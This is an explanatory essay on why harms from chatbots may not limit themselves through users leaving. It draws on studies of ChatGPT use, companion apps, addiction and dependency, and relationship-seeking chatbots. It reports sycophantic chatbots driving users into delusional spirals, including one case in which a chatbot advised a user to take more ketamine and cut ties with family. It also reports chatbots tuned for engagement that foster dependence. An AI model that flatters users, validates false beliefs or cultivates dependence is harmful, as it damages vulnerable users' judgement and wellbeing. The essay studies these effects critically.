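# Why chatbot harms may not limit themselves by driving users away

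## When does a harmful product correct itself because users leave?

Self-limiting harm shrinks without outside action, such as an inspection or a lawsuit, because the people whom a product hurts stop using it. For example, most customers who get food poisoning at a restaurant do not go back, so few of them eat many bad meals, and the lost business gives the owner a reason to find out what is wrong in the kitchen. Attrition, meaning that users stop or sharply reduce their use, limits the damage to each customer and alerts the seller to the problem.

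The loss of users may be a weak check on harm from chatbots such as ChatGPT. People use chatbots for company and advice as well as for help with work, and some of the harms that worry researchers, such as deepening isolation or a growing attachment to a false belief, could plausibly lead a person to use the chatbot more. In that case, the harm would not limit itself by driving users away. Companies may also fail to notice it, because they learn from records of use, where a harm that raises use can look like success. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but it helps to start with the conditions under which any product's harms limit themselves.

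### The chain of conditions

For departures to correct a harmful product, five things have to happen in order:

1. The user notices that something is wrong.
2. The user blames the product for it.
3. The user is able to leave.
4. The user does leave.
5. The maker sees the loss and reads it correctly.

The first four steps are enough to limit how much harm that user suffers, but without the fifth, the product stays the same and can harm each new customer in the same way. The losses at each step also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people a product harms notice the harm, 80% of those blame the product, and the same share continues through each of the other two steps on the user's side. Then only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) leave because of the harm and the majority stay, even though no single step looks especially weak.

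Slow harms may not drive users away because they are hard to notice. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but not a gradual shift in a person's confidence or reliance on an assistant. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the same account of events becomes more fixed. This is a hypothetical case from a position paper, but such a user might plausibly never reach a point where leaving seemed necessary.

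Even users who notice that they are lonelier than a year ago may blame a job, a breakup or an illness. Li and colleagues observe that when someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the use may be a response to it, or both. Researchers find these hard to separate even with repeated measurements and a comparison group, and the user has neither. Blaming the wrong cause can delay leaving, and it can also increase use. A person who blames the loneliness on other people may treat the chatbot as the remedy and use it more.

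Whether users can leave a harmful product depends partly on whether they have substitutes and partly on whether they feel compelled to keep using it. An employee cannot drop bad software that their firm has chosen, and an addicted smoker is free to quit only in a limited sense. Other users could leave but stay out of habit or because they judge that the benefits outweigh the harm. Staying for the second reason can be perfectly reasonable, so retention alone does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

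The maker also has to notice that users are leaving and work out why. A few hundred departures are hard to see in a service that gains thousands of new users a week, and a manager who does see them may blame the price. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a decline in quality by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Exit puts strong pressure on a firm, but the firm learns little about what is wrong unless customers also complain and give their reasons. The two also interfere with each other. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who could have explained where it was failing.

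Complaints, which Hirschman called voice, can take the place of departures when users stay because they have nowhere else to go. But complaining requires the same first two steps as leaving, since users must notice the harm and attribute it to the product. Hirschman argued that loyalty delays exit and so gives users more opportunity to complain, but critics have replied that loyal customers may keep quiet.

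### A drug people abandon and a habit they keep

Orlistat, a weight-loss drug, comes close to satisfying the whole chain. It blocks the enzymes that digest fat, so the body absorbs about 30% less of the fat in food. The rest passes through the gut and causes bowel trouble, which Li and Hao (2026), in *Orlistat*, describe as predictable and as a limit on how well patients keep to the treatment. Patients can easily identify the cause, and they can quit by skipping the next capsule. Sun, Kirby and colleagues (2014), in *Unplanned medication discontinuation as a potential pharmacovigilance signal*, followed 79 young people in Scotland whose family doctors had newly prescribed the drug. Of these, 52% had stopped within one month and 77% within three. The paper also cites a figure for adults, 30% of whom stopped within three months because of side effects they could not tolerate. Estimates of how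 many patients stay on the drug vary widely. *Clinical outcomes associated with anti-obesity medications in real-world practice*, a systematic review, lists one study in which 6% were still taking orlistat after a year and another in which almost 47% were.

Sun and colleagues wanted to use these departures as a warning system. Doctors report to regulators only 6–9% of the adult drug reactions they should, so a sudden wave of stopped prescriptions might reveal a problem sooner. But their data show how little a departure reveals about its cause. Most of the records gave no reason for stopping, so the researchers had to search the symptoms and treatments that doctors had noted in the three months before and after the last prescription. Six of the 79 patients had a record of a bladder catheter or urinary retention, and no other prescriptions that would explain it. This could be an unknown side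 effect or chance, and six patients are too few to tell. It is also an inference that early stopping generally reflects side effects and later stopping reflects disappointing results.

Gambling is the opposite case. *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024) reported that problem gamblers were 1.8% of adults in Connecticut and supplied 21.5% of revenue from all legal gambling in the state, including 51.0% of revenue from sports betting. Another 4.9% of adults were at risk of a gambling problem, and CT Mirror reported that the two groups together supplied nearly 71% of legal gambling revenue. The 62.6% of adults who gamble recreationally supplied the remaining 29% or so, which means a problem gambler brings in, on average, roughly 26 times as much as a recreational one. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that at-risk and problem gamblers in neighbouring Massachusetts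 were about 10% of residents and supplied 90% of casino revenue, up from 74% ten years earlier.

These figures have limits. The Connecticut survey had 5,239 respondents and a response rate of 12%. Fiedler et al. (2019) explain that a high share can arise because problem gamblers are common among a game's players or because each of them spends far more than other players. A share of revenue also doesn't show how long individual problem gamblers keep playing. It would look the same if they quit after a year and new ones took their place. The figures do show that the operator sees no loss at the time of the harm, because much of the harm is the money gamblers lose, which is the operator's income. A restaurant that harms its customers, by contrast, loses future sales.

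Ignorance is also not the main obstacle to quitting for many gamblers, and some know quite well what is hurting them. Connecticut lets people ban themselves from gambling by joining a list, and Volberg counts irrevocable bans of this kind among the state's best practices. Such a ban would have little point if people who wanted to stop could simply stop. Only 18% of the adults in the survey had heard of the programs.

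### What departures do to the data

People who leave a harmful product protect themselves, but they also drop out of the records, so researchers who study the remaining users find them in better shape than everyone who ever tried it. Drug researchers call this depletion of susceptibles, which Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024) define in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* as the early loss of patients at high risk of the outcome under study. Some of these patients stop the drug, and others suffer the outcome before researchers start counting it. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes those who remain as a healthier group that tolerates the drug well.

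Suppose 1,000 people start a drug and 100 of them react badly to it. Within a month, 80 of those 100 stop taking it, while everyone else continues. A researcher who starts counting in the second month finds 20 bad reactions among 920 patients. The drug then appears to cause bad reactions in about 2% of users, when the true figure is 10%.

The best-known real instance is hormone therapy for women after menopause. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not, and found less coronary heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to start the treatment. When other researchers reanalysed the first study's data, comparing women who were just starting hormones with women who did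 not start, they found a higher risk among the starters, much as in the trial. A commonly cited explanation, which the paper treats as one of several biases, is that women whom the treatment harmed early were less likely to be in the original comparison. Standard advice is now to follow people from the day they start. A company that surveys its current customers about a product's safety has the same problem as the first study, because customers harmed early may already have left.

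So far the missing people mislead only whoever reads the data. When a company retrains a product on the data, the loss can feed on itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied this process for systems such as speech recognisers, which make more errors for speakers with minority accents. In their model the number of users in a group changes from round to round as follows:

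users next round = users this round × ν(R) + b

Here R is the group's average error, ν(R) is the fraction of users who stay when the error is R, and b is the number of newcomers each round. The crucial assumption is that ν falls as R rises. If R stays fixed, the group settles at b/(1 − ν) users. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group that keeps 80% of its members settles at 5,000, and one that keeps half settles at 2,000.

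But the error changes over time, because the developer retrains the model each round to minimise the average error across its current users. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started at equal size and with similarly high accuracy. By chance, the model came to serve one group slightly worse. A few more of that group's members left, so the next model gave the group slightly less weight, and the group's errors rose again. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from that group. The researchers also proved that under some retention rules even the smallest imbalance between groups grows.

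The researchers also ran an experiment in which online workers copied out tweets using an autocomplete system, then answered whether they would keep using such a system. Some tweets were in African-American English and others in standard American English. The researchers fed the answers into their model of which users stay. This is weaker evidence than a record of users actually leaving, because the workers stated an intention about a short paid task and the later rounds were simulated. A different training method, which gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors, raised retention for the minority dialect from 0.7 to 0.85. This method works because bad service shows up as a large error, so it would not help people harmed by a product that serves them well by the measure used in training.

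### When the people it harms stay

If that model's assumption is reversed, so that ν rises with some kind of harm, the affected group no longer shrinks. Its members remain exposed and make up a growing share of the data, so a developer who fits the next version to current users fits it more closely to them. Behaviour that hurts people then looks popular because their continued use counts in the product's favour, whereas with attrition the danger is that the developer overlooks a harm because its victims have left.

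How far chatbots resemble this picture depends on who the heavy users are. A vulnerable user is someone whose risk of harm was already higher before use, for example because of isolation, mental illness, a crisis or youth. A harmed user is someone who is worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and feels less alone is vulnerable but may well not be harmed; Li and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness for the moment. Someone with no history of illness who develops a delusion through weeks of conversation is harmed without having been vulnerable. Conversation logs may contain signs of vulnerability, but judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared without the chatbot, which nobody observed. Some evidence suggests that heavy chatbot users fare worse than light ones, but this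 could be because use harms people, because troubled people use chatbots more, or both.

People's use of a chatbot affects its later behaviour through training. A chatbot begins as a language model that predicts text, and developers then adjust it towards answers that people like. In the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, called the reward model, to give answers numerical scores. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The scores estimate which answer a person would pick at that moment, without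 accounting for how the person fared a month later.

Some of the people who make these choices are paid raters, who are selected independently of which customers stay. Developers can also train a reward model on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their choices between two replies. Usage logs, which record conversations and return visits, give developers examples of user requests that they can use in training. The same logs yield engagement metrics, such as how many people come back the next day. Before a release, a company may run an A/B test, in which it gives a new version to a random set of users, compares their engagement with that of people on the old version, and keeps whichever does better. Companies differ in which of these signals they use and how heavily. But only people who still use the product can keep supplying user ratings and return visits.

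## Do vulnerable or harmed people use chatbots more?

The people who use a chatbot most generate the most return visits and have the most chances to rate its answers, so it matters who they are. Worries about heavy use often run three claims together:

1. Vulnerable people use chatbots more than other people do.
2. Heavy use makes people worse off.
3. People whom a chatbot has made worse off go on to use it more.

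Harm clearly doesn't limit itself if harmed people go on to use the chatbot more. Otherwise, attrition could still limit the harm even if the other two claims are both true. For example, lonely people might use a chatbot heavily, feel worse for it and quit. If vulnerable people simply use chatbots more, they will make up a large share of a company's records even if nobody is harmed.

The claims also need different evidence. To learn whether vulnerable people use chatbots more, researchers have to measure people's vulnerability first and their chatbot use afterwards. To learn whether heavy use harms people, they would ideally assign people at random to use a chatbot either heavily or little to not at all. The claim that harmed people use chatbots more is the hardest to test, because researchers must first establish that a chatbot harmed someone and then track what that person did next. A survey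 that measures mood and chatbot use on the same day cannot distinguish between the claims.

### A trial that randomised the chatbot but not the dose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The 981 adults who completed it were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to receive daily prompts on personal topics, receive daily prompts on impersonal topics, or talk about anything. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive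 use.

The researchers did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. Everyone had the same five-minute minimum and chose how much more to use it. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But that adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, such as a breakup that might make someone feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Some link between time spent and problematic use is also expected because the scale measures excessive use. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest for any participant was under 28, so the trial provides little evidence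 about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the strength of these links in the same trial. People who were less sociable at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), and people who used it more became less sociable (r = −0.217). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share under 1% of their variation in the first case and about 5% in the second. So the trial does contain evidence that people who are already vulnerable use chatbots more, but the tendency is tiny.

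The least sociable people also tended to become a little more sociable by the end, which seems to contradict the other two results. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually low once tend to score nearer the average the next time, whatever happens in between.

The randomised part of the trial gives some reason to doubt that extra time with ChatGPT is itself harmful. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given text. If the extra time were harmful, the engaging-voice group should have had worse outcomes, but OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reports that it did not. This is a weak test, because the difference was under two minutes a day and the voice may have had benefits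 that offset a harm. Some results favour the engaging voice. For example, among people who scored high on dependence after the first week, those with the engaging voice ended the study less dependent than those with text.

People assigned personal prompts ended slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues adjusted this comparison for time spent, which the assigned conversation type influenced, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

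Only 39% of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited completed the trial, so anyone who found the chatbot upsetting and dropped out is missing from the results. Participants also received $100 for finishing, which gave them a reason to continue that ordinary users don't have. The trial therefore cannot show whether people leave a chatbot that hurts them.

### Heavy users in ChatGPT's own records

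OpenAI also studied ordinary use alongside the trial. Its summary gives a figure of nearly 40 million interactions, which probably refers to classifications rather than conversations, since Phang and colleagues describe roughly 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations. A language model checked the conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, and no human read them. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's spoken mode with its heaviest users, meaning anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of spoken messages on at least one day of the study.

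Heavy users showed every kind of emotional sign more often than the random sample, and some signs more than twice as often, but a small minority accounted for much of this. Among about 6,000 heavy users who wrote mostly in English, most showed any given sign rarely or never, while the top tenth showed it regularly and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Most heavy users were apparently not using the chatbot for emotional support.

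The survey of 4,076 users found smaller differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The survey cannot show whether vulnerable people become heavy users, because users chose whether to answer and the questions covered their view of ChatGPT, not their mental health before they started using it.

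One part of this work followed heavy users with at least 14 days of activity for up to three months to see whether emotional signs became more or less frequent. The signs stayed level or declined in most people but rose in a small group. This is some evidence against a general rise in emotional reliance, but the small group is the one that matters here, and the researchers could not tell whether its members were responding to the chatbot or to events in their lives.

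### Total use and companionship

What people use a chatbot for may be a better guide to who is at risk than how much they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters such as romantic partners, fictional heroes and therapists. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions.

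People with few close friends and relatives did not use Character.AI more intensively than others, but they disclosed more about themselves and were modestly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. A person whose social network was one standard deviation smaller was about 3 percentage points more likely to name companionship, compared with 11.8% of users overall. The 11.8% figure probably understates companionship use, because 51.0% of users described their chatbot in their own terms with words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

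Intensive users reported higher well-being, while people who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between companionship users and others widened with intensity. This is because more intensive use went with higher well-being among people with other motives, while heavy and light companionship users were about equally well off. Among people with other motives, each standard deviation of intensity goes with an increase of 0.30 in well-being. For companionship users, the model adds −0.31 to that figure, which leaves almost exactly zero.

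The way intensity was measured may partly explain that positive link between intensity and well-being. The measure covers how often people use the product and how they feel about it, including pride in using it. Cheerful people may score higher on the questions about feelings. The link disappeared in the model based on shared chat histories.

More intense chatbot use was associated with an increase in well-being of about 0.36 for people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and about 0.14 for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues think this pattern suggests that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human friends. It also fits a more favourable reading, in which isolated people benefit most from heavy use. The results for companionship use support this reading less. If chatbot companionship made up for missing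 friends, the gap in well-being between companionship users and others should be smaller among isolated people, but the researchers found no sign that it was.

The survey reached only current users, so it could have the same depletion of susceptibles as the first hormone study. It also found that people who had used the service for longer used it more intensively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that use may deepen engagement, which leads to more use. But the same pattern would appear if half-hearted users quit early, leaving only enthusiasts.

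Studies of students also find that companionship use and total use have different links to well-being. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier, and felt less supported, than non-users. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms. Using AI for companionship was associated with slightly more symptoms, but the association was somewhat larger for writing or programming. A heavy workload could easily lead students both to use AI for writing or programming and to have more symptoms, and a similar background cause could explain the result for companionship.

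### Which way does the cause run?

The largest of these surveys has the same difficulty. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025, of whom 10.3% used AI at least once a day. Before any adjustment, 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of everyone else had at least moderate depressive symptoms. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms, which does not mean that 29% more of them had symptoms. Only personal use, not use for work or school, was significantly linked to symptoms.

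The same table can be read in the other direction. About 12.5% of people with at least moderate symptoms used AI daily, compared with just under 10% of the rest. This comparison seems to suggest that depressed people turn to AI, whereas the earlier one seemed to suggest that AI makes people depressed. The data don't favour either explanation, and Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit both equally well, or neither. Symptoms also didn't rise steadily with use. On a 27-point scale, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

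Following people over time helps separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by the same team, used earlier survey rounds, from June 2024 to January 2025, and analysed them as if they came from a trial. It compared depressive symptoms at a later round between people who used AI at least several times a week and people who used it less. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher). Even the upper end of that interval is smaller than the gaps in the one-off survey, which suggests that AI use does not cause most of those gaps, though the two studies defined frequent use differently.

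This is the best evidence so far against the claim that heavy use makes the average adult worse off. A serious weakness is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first round came back for the follow-up. If people who became depressed were less likely to answer another survey, the study would have missed them. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between types of people, but they do not rule out harm to vulnerable individuals. A severe effect on one user in several hundred would barely change the average.

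Chatbot use and loneliness may also increase each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis in which Dong and colleagues pooled 21 papers and found that each was associated with more of the other. If lonely people use chatbots more and this use makes them lonelier, some harmed users will increase their use. But a two-way link can also appear across a population when chatbot use makes some people lonelier and loneliness leads different people to use chatbots.

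### Relief for lonely users

Lonely people may use chatbots more because chatbots help them, just as people with headaches take more painkillers, so reverse causation is not necessarily a sign of trouble. Silicon Canals reports on five studies in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Some were experiments, and the longest followed people for a week.

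*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled seven randomised trials with 533 participants and found a small reduction in depressive symptoms, of a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on loneliness was not statistically significant. The trials tested these agents as an intervention, which is quite different from a person using a general chatbot alone, but they show that giving people such a system can leave them better off on average.

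But a chatbot can bring short-term relief and still cause long-term harm. A conversation may ease someone's loneliness for an evening while they put off calling a friend. A one-week study could not detect that kind of harm.

### Is heavy chatbot use an addiction?

If some people are addicted to chatbots, then some harmed people keep using them, because continuing despite harm is central to addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some people are addicted. They studied Reddit posts and distinguished three types of addiction: escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which the pull is towards ever more information. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the researchers compared 334 posts with six components of behavioural addiction. In the usual version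 of that list, the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, has to increase to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws the person back after attempts to quit.

Such posts are among the few sources in which people describe continuing to use a chatbot they believe is hurting them. The posts cannot show how common this is, because people who quit easily have little reason to post. They also rely on each person's own view of what caused the trouble.

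Some researchers, including Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, challenge the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Much of the dispute is about measurement. Many scales of AI dependence take their questions from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some newer ones may confuse emotional with functional dependence. An office worker who would struggle to write reports without ChatGPT depends on it functionally, much as an accountant depends on a spreadsheet. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies, found that researchers use inconsistent terms and that their measures often do not match the concepts they are meant to capture.

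The research behind these scales is also limited. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical papers on dependence and related ideas, and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six. Yan worked alone and did not keep full records of the search, so another reviewer might sort the papers differently. Other reviewers are also cautious about diagnosis. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, treats compulsive use as a real concern in vulnerable people but does not propose it as an established disorder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

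Strong attachment to chatbots is easier to document than addiction. Harvard D3 describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. Strong attachment isn't necessarily a sign of illness, since people are also attached to their spouses and pets. But whether users are addicted matters less here than whether they keep using a harmful chatbot, which they can do without being addicted.

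### How strong is the case for each claim?

The evidence that vulnerable people use chatbots more is fairly good for companionship but weak for total use. Lonely and isolated people seem more likely to seek company from a chatbot, and they tell it more about themselves. But a company that identified its heaviest users by hours alone would find a mix of enthusiasts, office workers and people in distress, with people in distress only slightly over-represented.

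Heavy use has not been proven to make people worse off. Heavy users often report worse outcomes, but none of these researchers randomised how much people used chatbots, and the follow-up study of American adults found no average effect. Harm to a small group is still quite possible, and so is harm from using chatbots for several hours a day, which the ChatGPT trial did not test.

There is very little direct evidence that people harmed by a chatbot go on to use it more. Forum posts suggest that this happens to some people, as do chat logs from users who developed delusions, but neither gives a rate. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to follow new users from their first day, identify those who come to harm, and keep tracking the ones who leave.

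## Why would someone keep using a chatbot that harms them?

Researchers have studied several reasons why people might keep using a chatbot that harms them. A person can crave conversations they no longer enjoy much, or not notice the harm. They may have let other sources of support lapse, so quitting would leave them with nobody to talk to. The product can also make leaving harder. The evidence for these explanations varies a lot in quality, and some of it suggests that many people do lose interest.

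### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still crave the next one. If the same happens with chatbots, people may keep coming back even as their enjoyment fades.

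*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 2,028 British adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

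The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. The researchers trained a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that changes how relationship-seeking its replies are, and used it at five settings from −1 to +1. At high settings the chatbot expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and treated the conversation as part of a growing bond, while at low settings it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one setting, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

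After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on 100-point scales. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. So slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

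Wanting showed the opposite pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over for the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Separation distress was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in all groups over the month, but faster with those versions. People who had used them also reported a greater intention to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they ended the month with no better emotional or social health than people who had used the cold versions. Their mood improved slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time.

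Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, so some of it may be a reaction to the ending. At the end of the study, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. On average, those who had used the relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those who had used the cold ones.

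Kirk and colleagues also calculated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell showed a pattern that the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. To find out how much the chatbot's behaviour contributed to it, they calculated a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine equal to 1 divided by the difference in risk between people exposed to something and people not exposed to it. The result was 23, so for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When the researchers compared people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics with people who had neither,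 the number was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

These figures are less alarming than the name makes them sound. "Harm" here means the pattern itself, and nobody showed that it made these people ill or unhappy. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to find the chatbot tedious. The pattern was common even among users of the cold versions, so relationship-seeking behaviour can explain only a modest part of it.

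Some results suggest that people do pull away. Both liking and wanting fell in 18.1% of participants, as one would expect if a product's appeal wears off. Engagement and attachment also peaked at a setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, the strongest setting, so making a chatbot too affectionate would reduce its appeal. But this would not discourage companies from making chatbots moderately warm. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their chatbot at a setting of 0.28, which suggests that developers could have made it more appealing by making it warmer.

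The study could not test whether people would leave, because participants received payment for their time and bonuses for completing each week. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions of the chatbot.

### Harm that conceals itself

Someone who does not know that a chatbot is harming them has no reason to leave because of the harm. If the chatbot has led them to a false belief, for example, they think the belief is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

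People often blame such cases on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. To test whether sycophancy can mislead only careless or unwell people, Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who reasons perfectly.

In their model, the user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

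1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly they believe one side, the more likely they are to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence to the user.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make it up. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so a user becomes 99% sure of the false answer after receiving 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

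In one simulation, the user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. When the user leans towards one side by chance, a sycophantic reply supports that side, which makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round. This can spiral until the user is sure of a false answer. In 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when all replies were, half of the users became sure of the false answer.

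Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the problem, but the chatbot can still select which facts to mention. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), whereas an impartial chatbot would report evidence for it only 40% of the time. So a user who keeps voicing the false opinion can receive mostly supporting evidence, even though all of the evidence is true.

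Warning the user is also only a partial remedy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to discount it. A chatbot that selected true facts misled the warned user more than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

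The model explains how a false belief can form, but it explains less about why someone would stay, because the simulated user cannot quit and has no friend or newspaper to consult. Still, the result suggests why such a user might not want to quit. To them, the evidence seems to keep growing, and the chatbot that supplied it will seem reliable. Real users can also stay after they become suspicious. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that both Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

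Users can also mistake harmful behaviour for good service. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality even though such answers worsened their judgement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found, however, that people viewed a chatbot more favourably when it seemed excited but not when it seemed obsequious. Users may therefore be less likely to notice sycophancy when it seems enthusiastic than when it seems obsequious.

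Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that a chatbot could hide harm by changing what a person cares about. Emotions help people notice what matters to them. If months of conversation reshape someone's emotions, they may stop caring about an old friendship and no longer notice that they have lost it. The new feelings seem like their own, so looking inward does not reveal the change.

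This is a philosophical argument, and it is hard to test. Friends, jobs and books also change what people care about, and someone who says they are happier with fewer friends may be right. To tell harm from an ordinary change of mind, researchers would need a standard other than the person's present feelings, such as what the person wanted before using the chatbot or how they function at work and at home. Kirk and colleagues' results also suggest that people notice some changes, since participants reported that the relationship-seeking chatbot became less engaging and that they felt less understood by it.

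### Chat logs from people who came to harm

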